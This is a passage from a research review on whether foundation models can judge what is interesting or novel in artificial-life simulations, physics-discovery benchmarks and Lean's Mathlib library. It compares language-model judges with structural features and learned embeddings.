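Kumar and colleagues suggest searching for physical rules whose structures a foundation model "considers natural". Their example is the Wolfram Physics Project, in which Stephen Wolfram and others look for a simple rule that could generate our universe. The project models the universe as a hypergraph, a set of abstract points joined by relations that can each link several points. An update rule repeatedly replaces small patterns of relations with others, and Wolfram hopes that space and matter emerge after enough replacements. Kumar and colleagues describe the search in one sentence and report no experiment.

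The criterion favours universes like ours because every photograph in a model's training data comes from this one. A model that compares structures with those photographs will tend to prefer rules that produce branches, ripples and spirals. Such resemblance is a loose guide even to our own universe's rule, since different laws can produce the same picture. If gravity weakened slightly faster with distance than it does, the planets' elliptical orbits would slowly rotate, yet a snapshot of the solar system would look ordinary. The criterion would also give a low score to a universe full of stable, intricate structures unlike anything in our own.

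A hypergraph also has no fixed appearance. Someone has to choose a program to arrange its points on a page, and many of these programs pull linked points together into rounded, web-like shapes. Some of the natural look would then come from the program.

A model could be good at predicting what an unfamiliar system will do next without being able to find the law behind it, and it could find the law without knowing which of the system's phenomena deserve attention. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before anyone had a law of gravity, and a physicist who has the law still has to decide that Saturn's rings are worth studying. Interestingness judgments depend on knowing what deserves attention, but most of the available evidence is about prediction and finding laws.

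### Predicting cellular automata

Pretrained models can learn to predict unfamiliar dynamics from a modest number of examples. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared CogVideoX1.5-5B, a video generator, with Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. Both models received pairs of grids from a cellular automaton, one before an update and one after. The video model received them as pictures and the language model as text. The researchers froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell was right.

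After 30 examples from the Game of Life, the video model predicted 96 per cent of new grids perfectly and the language model 63 per cent. With 300 examples, the language model was also perfect on all five Life-like rules tested. The gap was larger for Langton's ant, an automaton in which a single ant turns left or right depending on the colour of its cell and changes that colour as it leaves. After 1,000 examples, the video model predicted the grid ten steps ahead 98 per cent of the time and the language model 47 per cent. On one-dimensional automata, the two models did about equally well.

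Thirty grids contain a lot of information about a Life-like rule, which consists of only 18 yes-or-no choices. Every cell in every grid shows the result of one of those choices. A program given the form of the rule could probably work out all 18 from one or two large grids. The models also had to learn the form, so their slower learning is unsurprising. Repeating the experiment with the same networks starting from random weights would show how much pretraining helped.

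The result supports using a judge that trains on the simulations it will assess, which CLIP does not do in ASAL.

Acuaviva and colleagues also report a less encouraging test of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model like the one that sets goals in ASAL++. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, the model did no better with text and a picture than with text alone, and it solved none from pictures alone. A simpler task only required it to copy out the numbers in a picture, but after training on up to ten examples, it nearly always repeated a grid from its training set. The test and the model are both small, but the results add to the doubt about how much ASAL++'s goals depend on what is in the video.

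### Kepler without Newton

Accurate prediction does not require knowing the underlying law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns such as ellipses, but explaining those patterns and extending them to other problems required Isaac Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained on orbits would learn Newton's laws.

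Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented as a sequence of positions for the planets and their sun. The network predicted orbits in new systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

To find out what the network had learned, the team developed the inductive bias probe. It relies on the fact that a learner with little data has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, so its guesses reveal what those assumptions are. For orbits, the probe works like this:

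1. The researchers specify the system's state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next. Under Newton's laws these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a small task in which the right answer depends only on the state, and provide 100 examples.
3. They train a copy of the network on those examples and record its answers for new orbits.
4. They repeat this for 100 invented tasks.
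5. They check whether orbits in similar states get similar answers, and orbits in different states get different ones.

When there are only a few possible states and each answer is yes or no, two quantities summarise the result:

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that answered yes to everything would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish states at all, so a network needs to do well on both measures.

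The orbit network did badly on the probe. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that had the true state, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

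That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple method was given the masses and the network was given only positions. A light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred it from positions. The team partly compensated by giving the network two known force values from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ), so the missing masses probably don't explain the whole failure.

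Earlier work recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but Vafa and colleagues note that the network it used had Newton's laws of motion built in. Researchers can't build in the laws of a universe if nobody knows them.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what their training task requires. Networks trained on lists of moves proposed legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but in the probe they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

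### What this means for a judge

A judge looking for a new regularity has to group systems by the laws they obey, even if the systems look different. The orbit results show that a model can predict its training data almost perfectly without grouping systems this way. We have even less reason to expect such grouping from CLIP, which was never trained to predict motion.

However, these networks were not judging what is interesting, and a model may not need to have learned the underlying law to detect something odd. If a planet suddenly left its elliptical orbit, the orbit network's prediction error would probably jump, and a search program could use that jump as a signal.

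Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to predict the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training data, but they did not recognise that it applied here. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well behind the best.

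### Finding altered laws by experiment

NewtonBench, released in 2025, is one of several newer benchmarks that let a model run its own experiments. It contains 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark's designers altered standard laws so that a model could not succeed by remembering them, but kept the units consistent. The model chooses what to measure and must recover the altered equation. In the original tests, frontier models solved about 30 per cent of the complex tasks, and a little noise in the measurements halved their performance.

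Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the latest scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They tested three models with and without EpiCompass, a system that records the evidence for and against each hypothesis. EpiCompass also has the model propose four hypotheses at a time and choose the most promising. The table gives the percentage of equations recovered.

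| Model | Ordinary agent | With EpiCompass | Hardest tasks, with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 16.7 |

None of these is among the strongest current models, which may do considerably better. All three still recovered many equations they could not have looked up.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the relevant variables in each NewtonBench task are already known, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can tell what matters. For example, a model asked to relate force to two masses and a distance doesn't have to work out that mass is worth measuring.

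*DiscoverPhysics*, by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), leaves more for the model to work out. Its 22 simulated worlds have features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that periodically reverse. The model places test particles, receives their paths, then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. It passes if the program's error is below 10 per cent of the natural variation in the paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against an expert's marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26 per cent of worlds on a single attempt and 50 per cent within five. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds where they could not directly observe the main thing to be discovered.

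The benchmark also shows that better predictions don't always lead to better explanations. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that the model settled on one kind of law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it. When Yu and colleagues added EpiCompass to Gemini-3.7-Flash, the model's prediction error fell to a tenth of its previous level, but its average explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

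EpiCompass also helped least with choosing which directions to explore, the ability that most resembles an interestingness judgment. In tests of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, it reduced the share of runs in which the model explored too narrowly or neglected a relevant direction only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. The share in which the model kept a hypothesis despite contrary evidence fell further, from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent.

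### Noticing without being told

In both benchmarks, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that help. Its system, LongChang, puts a language model in a simulated glass room with a few balls and boxes. The model can push, throw and lift things, and build its own instruments. Its instructions begin "Explore freely and report what you learn" and don't mention strange physics. Of the 15 rooms, one has ordinary physics and each of the others has one altered law. For example, heavier objects fall more slowly in one room, and balls swap colours when they touch in another.

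Only one of the 12 models, GPT-6-Astra, made any discoveries, succeeding in 16.7 per cent of its runs in the altered rooms. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a model can identify what deserves attention. In one run, in a room where a hidden force drives a red ball north, GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving by itself and postponed its planned experiment to find out why. In another run, Gemini-3.7-Flash observed a similar movement and carried on with its plan.

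The low scores don't necessarily mean that the models failed to notice what was odd, because LongChang sets a high bar for a discovery. The report must identify the objects the law affects and the conditions under which it applies, and must support every claim with experiments. In one run, GPT-6-Astra noticed that two red balls attracted each other, but this didn't count because it had not established how the attraction varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7 per cent of its runs but scored zero because none of its reports met the standard of evidence. (The judge was GPT-6.1-Sol, made by the same company as the only successful model, so a second judge would be a useful check.)

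Telling GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue, raised its successes only from 7 to 12 in 42 runs (28.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the main obstacle were knowing where to look, the clue should have helped much more, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out the complete law. A more direct measure of attention would be how often each model followed up an anomaly it had observed, whether or not it then found the law.

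Models also reported strange physics where there was none. In the ordinary room, Yang and colleagues rejected 36 per cent of reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball had rolled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push. None of GPT-6-Astra's reports on this room were rejected.

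Even a perfect score on LongChang would leave the Wolfram proposal in doubt. A ball that starts moving by itself stands out because everything else in the room behaves normally, and the models have learned what is normal from their training data. In a hypergraph universe nothing behaves like ordinary matter, so a judge that looked for departures from ordinary physics would find them everywhere and have no basis for preferring one to another.

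## Does the judge assess a result or know its reputation?

A language model that rates the Pythagorean theorem as important may be responding to the statement itself, or to the thousands of pages in its training data that call the theorem important. Only the ability to judge the statement itself would help in an unfamiliar domain. These explanations are hard to separate in artificial life, where there are few records of what specialists found worth keeping. Mathematics allows a cleaner test because it is well covered in training data, mathematicians leave records of the theorems they single out, and a program can measure each theorem's structure. Researchers can therefore study what a judge's success depends on and whether that would be available in a new domain.

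Mathematics also needs a judge, for the same reason artificial life does. A proof checker can confirm that a derivation is valid, but *Flood and Harvest* (2026) points out that it does not certify that the theorem was worth proving. Rewarding novelty does not solve this problem either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) observes that rewarding every new state works well for an agent learning a maze but not for mathematics, where only some new states are interesting.

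### Three records of what mathematicians single out

The most direct test comes from Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?* The study uses Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It covers 237,115 theorems and three records of which ones people singled out:

- **Main results.** Contributors begin many files with a list of the file's main results. These lists contain 3,205 theorems.
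- **Curated lists.** Four lists maintained alongside Mathlib, including 100 famous theorems and a standard undergraduate curriculum, link to 414 theorems.
- **Names.** For 1,684 theorems, the attached comment calls the theorem by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

No two records share more than about a tenth of their combined theorems, so a pattern that holds in all three is unlikely to come from one group's habits.

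Gangloff then computed features that are available as soon as someone has proved a theorem. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how well a language model predicts its wording. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and the range of subfields it draws on. One important feature is dependency height, the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. If A uses B and B uses C, which uses nothing, A has a height of 2. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to give each feature a weight, then tested the weights on files left out of the fitting.

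The competing judges were Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, two open language models from 2024. Each was prompted to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider a result, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a model split evenly between 3 and 4 scores the theorem 3.5. A placeholder replaced the theorem's name, and neither model was trained on the three records.

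### How the features and the judge compare

The table gives the AUROC, another name for the AUC Yin used for self-replication. Here it measures how reliably a score ranks the theorems people singled out higher than others in the same subfield, and 0.5 is again chance.

| Basis for the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
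| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Everything measured on the proof | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Everything measured on the statement | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All features available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, given the statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features plus Qwen2.5-32B | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The full set of features beat the judge on all three records, and combining the features with the judge did better still. No single feature came close to the full set. Adding information about how often later theorems used a result changed the features' scores by at most 0.003. This is consistent with the finding in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) that a central position in the library's network reflects the needs of the programming language more than mathematical relevance.

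The judge was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only the statement, while the features also describe the proof. Gangloff therefore gave Qwen2.5-32B the proofs too for about 24,000 theorems, which raised its scores by 0.03 to 0.05. On this subset, the judge scored 0.761 for main results, compared with 0.748 for the features, 0.820 compared with 0.775 for curated lists, and 0.794 compared with 0.812 for names. Of these differences, only the judge's lead of 0.045 on curated lists was clearly more than chance. Adding the features still improved the judge's scores on all three records, to 0.790, 0.834 and 0.835.

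The features had their own advantage because the study fitted their weights to the records, while the judge had no such training. A tie is therefore a respectable result for the judge.

### Knowing the canon

Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on curated lists to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. Gangloff reaches this explanation by ruling out another, that the judge simply remembered famous statements. If it did, its lead should be largest on the lists of landmark theorems, disappear on the undergraduate curriculum, and extend to named theorems. Instead, its lead was about the same on every list (0.046 to 0.061), and it trailed the features on named theorems.

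Undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a model that remembered common statements could also do well on the curriculum, which weakens this argument. The evidence from named theorems also has weaknesses. The record includes comments with phrases such as "key technical lemma", and only 49 per cent of its entries contain a possessive or hyphenated name. Of the study's two estimates of the judge's deficit there, 0.018 is within the range of chance and 0.023 is not.

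For an unfamiliar domain, however, it hardly matters whether the judge remembers statements or knows the canon, because both are knowledge of what a community thinks, and a new domain has no such community. Two of the three records are close to records of reputation, since a theorem usually has to become well known before it gets a name or a place on a list of landmarks. The third record, a file's main results, is closer to a judgment of the theorem itself, and there the judge had no clear advantage over the features.

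The features probably reflect some reputation too. One of them measures how predictable a statement's wording is to Qwen3, another pretrained language model. A statement may be predictable because it is simple or because it appeared many times in the model's training data. Ranking theorems by this feature alone, with the most predictable first, gives an AUROC of about 0.70 on curated lists and on names, almost as good as dependency height, but it is useless on main results. The proof features, which depend much less on pretrained models, scored 0.744 on curated lists, well below the judge's 0.814 from the statement alone.

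A theorem can still be recognisable after its name is replaced. For example, a statement about a prime number p and the remainder when a<sup>p</sup> is divided by p is recognisably Fermat's little theorem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests for recognition more thoroughly, using legal cases. It compares a model's accuracy on a passage from a court opinion with its accuracy when a rewriter has replaced the case names, when the citation is missing, and when the model gets only the citation. High accuracy from the citation alone means that the model knows the case, while accuracy that persists with the names replaced or the citation missing does not depend on knowing it.

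A similar test in Mathlib would replace each concept's name, such as "prime" or "compact", with an invented word used consistently. The logical structure would stay the same, so the proof features would barely change. The fall in the judge's score would show how much it had relied on recognising the concepts.

### Testing for memory of particular papers

A judge might also do well because its training data included the paper that a result comes from. To test this, Gangloff used 384,000 results from 20,144 ordinary research papers written between 2010 and 2018. The task was to distinguish the results stated in a paper's introduction from the other results in the same paper. Few of these results are famous, so knowing the famous ones helps little. The judge scored 0.669 from the statements alone, compared with 0.529 for the statement features and 0.626 for the proof features.

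The study then repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the judge and of the models behind the features. The judge's score rose slightly, from 0.674 on comparable older papers to 0.702, whereas it should have fallen if the judge had relied on remembering papers. The features' score also rose, from 0.526 to 0.590.

Gangloff attributes the rise to gaps in the older source files, which often lack proofs and cross-references. That explains the rise better for the features than for the judge, which received only statements. Something else may therefore have made the newer papers easier for the judge, and it could have hidden a small drop in score from not having seen them in training. Even so, a score of 0.702 on papers the judge cannot have seen is good evidence that it does more than recall papers from training.

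The judge may still be responding to presentation. Authors write an introduction for readers who have not yet learned the paper's notation, so theorems stated there are likely to be more polished and self-contained than lemmas in the body. A judge could pick them out by style without assessing the mathematics.

Later citations provide a partial check. Gangloff collected sentences from later papers that cite a result by number, such as "Theorem 3.2", and tested how well each method predicted which of a paper's results were cited this way. The judge scored 0.591 and the features 0.569. A simpler method scored 0.625 using only the result's label (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma) and whether it was in the introduction. Among results in the introduction, the judge and features together scored 0.573, so some ability remains after controlling for position, but it is modest.

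A test of a newer model on a different task gave a similar result. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) had GPT-5.5 predict whether conferences had accepted machine-learning papers, then asked it in five ways whether it remembered each decision. On papers submitted to the conference ICLR, it was right 58 per cent of the time when it claimed to remember the decision and 65 per cent when it did not. On a second set of papers, the figures were 67 and 66 per cent, so recognising a paper did not help. But much less is written online about the decision on an ordinary conference paper than about a famous theorem, so this result does not rule out reliance on reputation when a model judges well-known work.

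A judge may still recognize papers published after its training data ended. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Prestige over merit* that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six out of ten such papers, because earlier versions or news coverage had already circulated. They also found that identical manuscripts got lower quality scores when the supposed author came from a less prestigious university. Gangloff's test is less exposed to both problems, because its new papers first appeared online more than a year after the judge's release and the judge received no author names.

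### A consensus learned as meaning

Memory tests that change the wording or use recent papers can miss a subtler kind of reputation. A model may not remember any particular paper but may have learned what sort of paper people cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, had 11 models choose up to ten papers to cite from random sets of 30. The abstracts were real, but the authors were invented and the citation counts were hidden. The models strongly favoured the same papers, while the pooled choices of eight experts showed no comparable preference. (One expert completed 41 of the 53 sets, so this is limited evidence about experts in general.)

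GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed when other models rewrote the abstracts. For the four rewrites that kept the meaning but removed nearly all the original phrasing, the correlation between its old and new preferences was at least 0.96, so it was responding to content. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models had absorbed a consensus about what deserves citation or had each arrived at a similar judgment of what a citable paper looks like.

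They also ran the experiment with model-written papers, which no training data contained. Each model still concentrated its citations on a few papers, but the models no longer agreed on which ones. This would fit the models having absorbed a consensus about human research, although the generated papers may simply have given them less to agree on. In a search of an unfamiliar domain, then, a model can have strong and stable preferences even without reputations to draw on, and other models may not share them.

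### Do structural features transfer?

The features would be more useful in a new domain if their weights did not have to be learned there. Gangloff took weights fitted on Mathlib and applied them to Metamath and HOL Light, two older libraries with different logics and contributors. Only five features, none of which uses a language model, exist in all three libraries: statement size, number of hypotheses, relative proof length, dependency height and the spread of subfields.

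| What the weights had to predict | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath: list of 100 theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath: results named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath: results with other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light: list of 100 theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light: results named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light: results with other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

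For results named after people, Mathlib's weights did slightly better than each library's own. This is encouraging, but the three libraries cover much of the same classical mathematics, and the list of 100 theorems is also part of Mathlib's curated lists. The weights still worked with a different logic and different conventions, which is a much easier test than a different subject.

Comparisons between subfields are better evidence on that point. Weights fitted to one subfield did no better in that subfield than weights fitted to all of Mathlib, and they did worse on main results. In probability, combinatorics and computability, weights learned only from other subfields picked out theorems named after people about as well as weights learned from the subfield itself. Someone starting a new branch of mathematics could therefore reasonably begin with weights from existing branches.

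In the table, Mathlib's weights failed on Metamath's results with other names, ranking them below ordinary results. These are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the weights favour results with short statements, long proofs and a deep chain of earlier results behind them. The first important results in a new domain are likely to be elementary too. Early on, no deep chains exist, so dependency height can barely distinguish one result from another.

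Language models seem to have a related bias. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), people and 12 models rated competition problems for interest and difficulty. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with about 90 per cent or more for the reasoning models. A judge that treats difficulty as interest would tend to overlook a simple fact that opens up a new subject.

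Structural features also need a structure to measure. They fell well behind the judge on ordinary research papers, where authors leave many dependencies implicit. A Lenia world has no statement or proof, so researchers would have to find other properties to measure instead, and they would have no record of past selections for weighting them.

### What remains without a canon

If Gangloff is right about the canon, the judge's lead on curated lists should disappear in a domain without a canon. Its performance could fall by much more than that lead, because its remaining success may depend on familiar concepts and the usual style of mathematical writing. Even the papers posted after the judge's release used established terms to address established problems.

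Qwen2.5-32B is also far behind current models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on which of two papers had more citations, counting an answer only if it was correct with the papers in both orders. Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.5 per cent overall and 73.5 per cent in mathematics, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 and 84.8 per cent. A current model might well beat Gangloff's features, but it would also have more information about reputation to draw on. GPT-5.4's training data may reflect the later success of the papers in this test.

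Training can improve a judge in fields outside the training examples. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on citation comparisons from computer science alone, its score in mathematics rose from 73.5 to 87.3 per cent, about as high as when they trained it on all fields. This suggests that some signs of a promising paper are common to several sciences. But the model had already learned from web data that included mathematics, which was missing only from the extra training.

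A model that scores better on citations does not necessarily judge originality better. In an expert study of 50 research questions, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that experts and current models differed greatly on whether a question was non-obvious. The models preferred questions written by GPT-5.5, many of which the experts considered unoriginal or narrow.

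The records in Mathlib are also an imperfect standard. Gangloff acknowledges that a theorem can enter a curriculum because it is easy to teach, or get a name because its author was well known, while an interesting lemma goes unnoticed in a long proof. The study therefore measures how well the features and the judge predict mathematicians' selections, which are related to interest but not equivalent to it.

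Definitions may be the closest mathematical equivalent of the discoveries that matter in a new domain, because they determine what there is to prove theorems about. Mathlib's contributors list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. The judge picked these out with an AUROC of only 0.549, while the features available when someone writes a definition reached 0.609. Measures of later use reached 0.677, although they had added nothing for theorems. A definition's form did not help predict how much people would later use it. Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics keep new definitions provisionally, try to state and prove things with them, and judge them by how useful they turn out to be.

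## What could judge novelty where human experience is no guide?

Gangloff suggests judging new definitions by their later use, which relies on evidence from the domain itself instead of a record of human taste. Artificial-life researchers have tried several similar judges. In an unfamiliar domain, such a judge has to ignore noise, which is always new, and work without a model trained on human pictures or writing.

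### Features learned from the simulation

A search program can train a small neural network on its own results, without captions or photographs. The network is usually an autoencoder, which is trained to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from that list. An autoencoder can rebuild Lenia patterns well only if the list records the main ways they differ, so the list can serve as an embedding.

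Reinke and colleagues used an embedding of this kind for intrinsically motivated goal exploration, a method that comes from robotics. The program starts with a batch of random runs and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a random point in the embedding as a goal.
2. It finds the earlier run whose result lies closest to that point.
3. It changes that run's parameters slightly and runs the simulation again.
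4. It stores the result, even if the result is nowhere near the goal.

The goals come from a box that encloses every result so far. Much of the box is empty, so many of the goals lie far from anything the search has found, and aiming at them leads it to new results.

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) tested how much the choice of embedding matters by running this search in Lenia with five sets of eight features. Formulas for textures, outlines and general statistics of a pattern's activity produced three of the sets, and autoencoders produced the other two. To measure diversity, they divided each feature's range into 20 intervals and counted how many of the resulting boxes contained at least one pattern.

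Each search produced results that were diverse when measured by its own features but much less diverse when measured by the other four feature sets. The team designed the texture features to cover textures in general, but the search that used them found only vertical stripes of many different widths.

Etcheverry and colleagues conclude that no single measure of diversity is correct, because what counts as interesting depends on who will use the results. Their experiment shows only that these five measures disagree. The team did not try pooling all 40 features, which might have suited more users. Still, the result is another reason to check ASAL's collections with a measure other than CLIP.

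Their own system, HOLMES, builds several embeddings as it goes. It starts with one small autoencoder. When that network stops getting better at rebuilding images, the program freezes it, sorts the patterns into two groups, and starts a new autoencoder for each group. After 11 splits it had 23 autoencoders. Together they were still smaller than the single large autoencoder the team used for comparison.

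The large autoencoder's features stopped changing after it had trained on only 200 patterns. A judge trained inside a domain can therefore have its own bias, with the first patterns the search happens to find determining which differences count. HOLMES's separate networks learned very different features from one another. Its search also found Lenia patterns that emit other patterns. Chan's original paper had left open whether such patterns exist. Because the discovery answers that question, it is a more definite claim to novelty than ASAL's "previously unseen" lifeforms.

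It is less clear how these features would cope with noise. An autoencoder can't rebuild random pixels from eight numbers, so it will probably give all static similar lists of numbers, which would take up little of the embedding. The same loss of detail hides fine textures, which is why Etcheverry and colleagues trained one of their autoencoders on small patches of the image. HOLMES might have a further problem, because it splits a group and starts two more networks mainly when the group's network stops improving, and a network that received only static would stop improving almost at once. Unless a user intervenes, every group at the end of a branch gets an equal share of the goals, so groups of static could take up much of the search. Lenia may produce too little static for this to have mattered in the experiments.

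### Rewarding stability

The unsupervised version of Leniabreeder, described in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, also trains an autoencoder on the search's own patterns. It encodes many steps of each run instead of only the last. The average of these lists describes the pattern, and the program compares patterns with similar averages by their stability:

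stability = − (average distance between the list at each step and the run's average list).

A pattern scores badly if its lists jump about, which should count against flickering noise. But if the autoencoder gives all static roughly the same list, static will look stable. As a simpler safeguard, Leniabreeder also discards any pattern whose mass falls too low, grows too high or spreads too far. The researchers chose those limits by hand, but the limits don't require a model trained on human data.

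The paper acknowledges that the stability score penalises patterns that pulse regularly or move chaotically. The autoencoder is also sensitive to rotation, so the same creature facing another way can count as a different one. Two measures of the population's diversity kept rising over a million simulations. One of them, pixel variance, does not use the autoencoder, but rotated copies could raise it too. The paper's suggestion that the diversity may be unbounded goes well beyond this evidence.

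In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) tried to improve the search by also rewarding patterns for being far from the average and for lying in sparsely filled regions of the embedding. In 50 trials of each version, the diversity of the final population rose by 0.91 per cent and average mass by 0.73 per cent. Complexity, measured by the compressed file size of each pattern's frames, fell by 1.06 per cent. All three differences were statistically significant but tiny. Lorantos and Spector interpret the fall in complexity as a sign of more modular structure, but they would presumably have counted a rise as success too, so the change in complexity is weak evidence for or against an improvement.

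An experiment from the HOLMES project gives some support to Kumar and colleagues' objection that images from a single substrate are too alike to teach a network human-like distinctions. To choose a fair test for each kind of pattern, Etcheverry and colleagues checked which of the five feature sets best matched a human evaluator's sense of diversity. The outline features matched best for compact patterns, with 98 per cent agreement, and the general statistics matched best for patterns that spread across the grid, with 92 per cent. The autoencoders were not the best match for either kind of pattern.

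The same figures weaken the case for CLIP. Eight numbers from a formula that predates foundation models by decades matched the evaluator's judgments of compact patterns almost perfectly. One evaluator's judgments are weak evidence, but they suggest that matching human perception within a narrow domain may not require a model trained on the web. If human perception isn't the standard, Kumar and colleagues' objection doesn't apply.

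### Measures chosen for the system

Researchers can also decide in advance which properties matter and measure them directly. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* does this by running the four-step search described above with seven measurements in place of a learned embedding. In its version of Flow-Lenia, each piece of matter carries its own rule settings, so matter with different rules can compete within one world.

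One of the measurements is evolutionary activity:

evolutionary activity = the sum, over all rules and all time steps, of (the rise in the rule's share of the matter)².

Falls in a rule's share count as zero. Squaring the gains favours rapid takeovers over slow drift. A jump from 10 to 30 per cent in one step adds 0.2², or 0.04, while the same gain made in twenty steps of one point each adds only 0.002.

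Evolutionary activity filters out fine-grained noise well. In a version of Flow-Lenia that blended the rules wherever matter met, nearly every cell ended up with its own rule, and activity was close to zero. But the measure doesn't filter out large random swings, because the formula ignores why a rule spread and counts a lucky takeover as much as an adaptive one.

Another measurement is the size of an MP4 video of the run, a rough estimate of how much information is needed to describe the run. The team found that chaotic stages compressed poorly and stable ones compressed well, so a search for the largest file would favour chaos and fail the noise test. Goal exploration reduces this bias because it aims for high, low and middling values of each measurement instead of maximising any of them, so very large files are only some of its targets. The other five measurements record how unevenly matter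 is spread across the grid at different resolutions.

The search produced much more varied worlds than random parameters did. The average distance between its worlds was 0.874, compared with 0.476 for random search. When each measurement was divided into five intervals, the search reached 576 of the resulting boxes and random search reached 205. Random search is a weak baseline here, because only the other method targeted these measurements. The videos are more interesting. Some show dense clumps like bacterial colonies, and in others large patterns seem to feed on smaller ones. The team reran 40 of the worlds on grids up to six times as wide and found coherent structures larger than an entire world at the original size.

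Goals based on a simple measurement can produce behaviour that the measurement doesn't describe. In a second experiment, the team placed all the matter in one corner of a world full of walls and set goals only for the final position of its centre of mass. Some of the resulting patterns broke into smaller, faster pieces that could get through narrow corridors. Cvjetko and colleagues similarly obtained solitons by training an agent to hold the total mass at a target. Their targets also excluded grid-filling noise, because random values between 0 and 1 on their 64 × 64 grid would have a mass of about 2,048, and no training target was above 200.

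The difficulty is that someone has to know what to measure. Measuring evolutionary activity requires rules that matter can inherit, and ordinary Lenia has none. Even in Flow-Lenia, two of the coarser measures of how matter is distributed gave nearly the same value for every world at the larger scales. The team also reports that the most interesting worlds balanced several measurements rather than maximising any one. They reached that conclusion by watching the videos, so it still depended on human judgment.

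### Interest as future compression

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) proposes a definition of interestingness meant to apply to any domain. It starts from the idea that finding a pattern in something lets us describe it more briefly. For example, a very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

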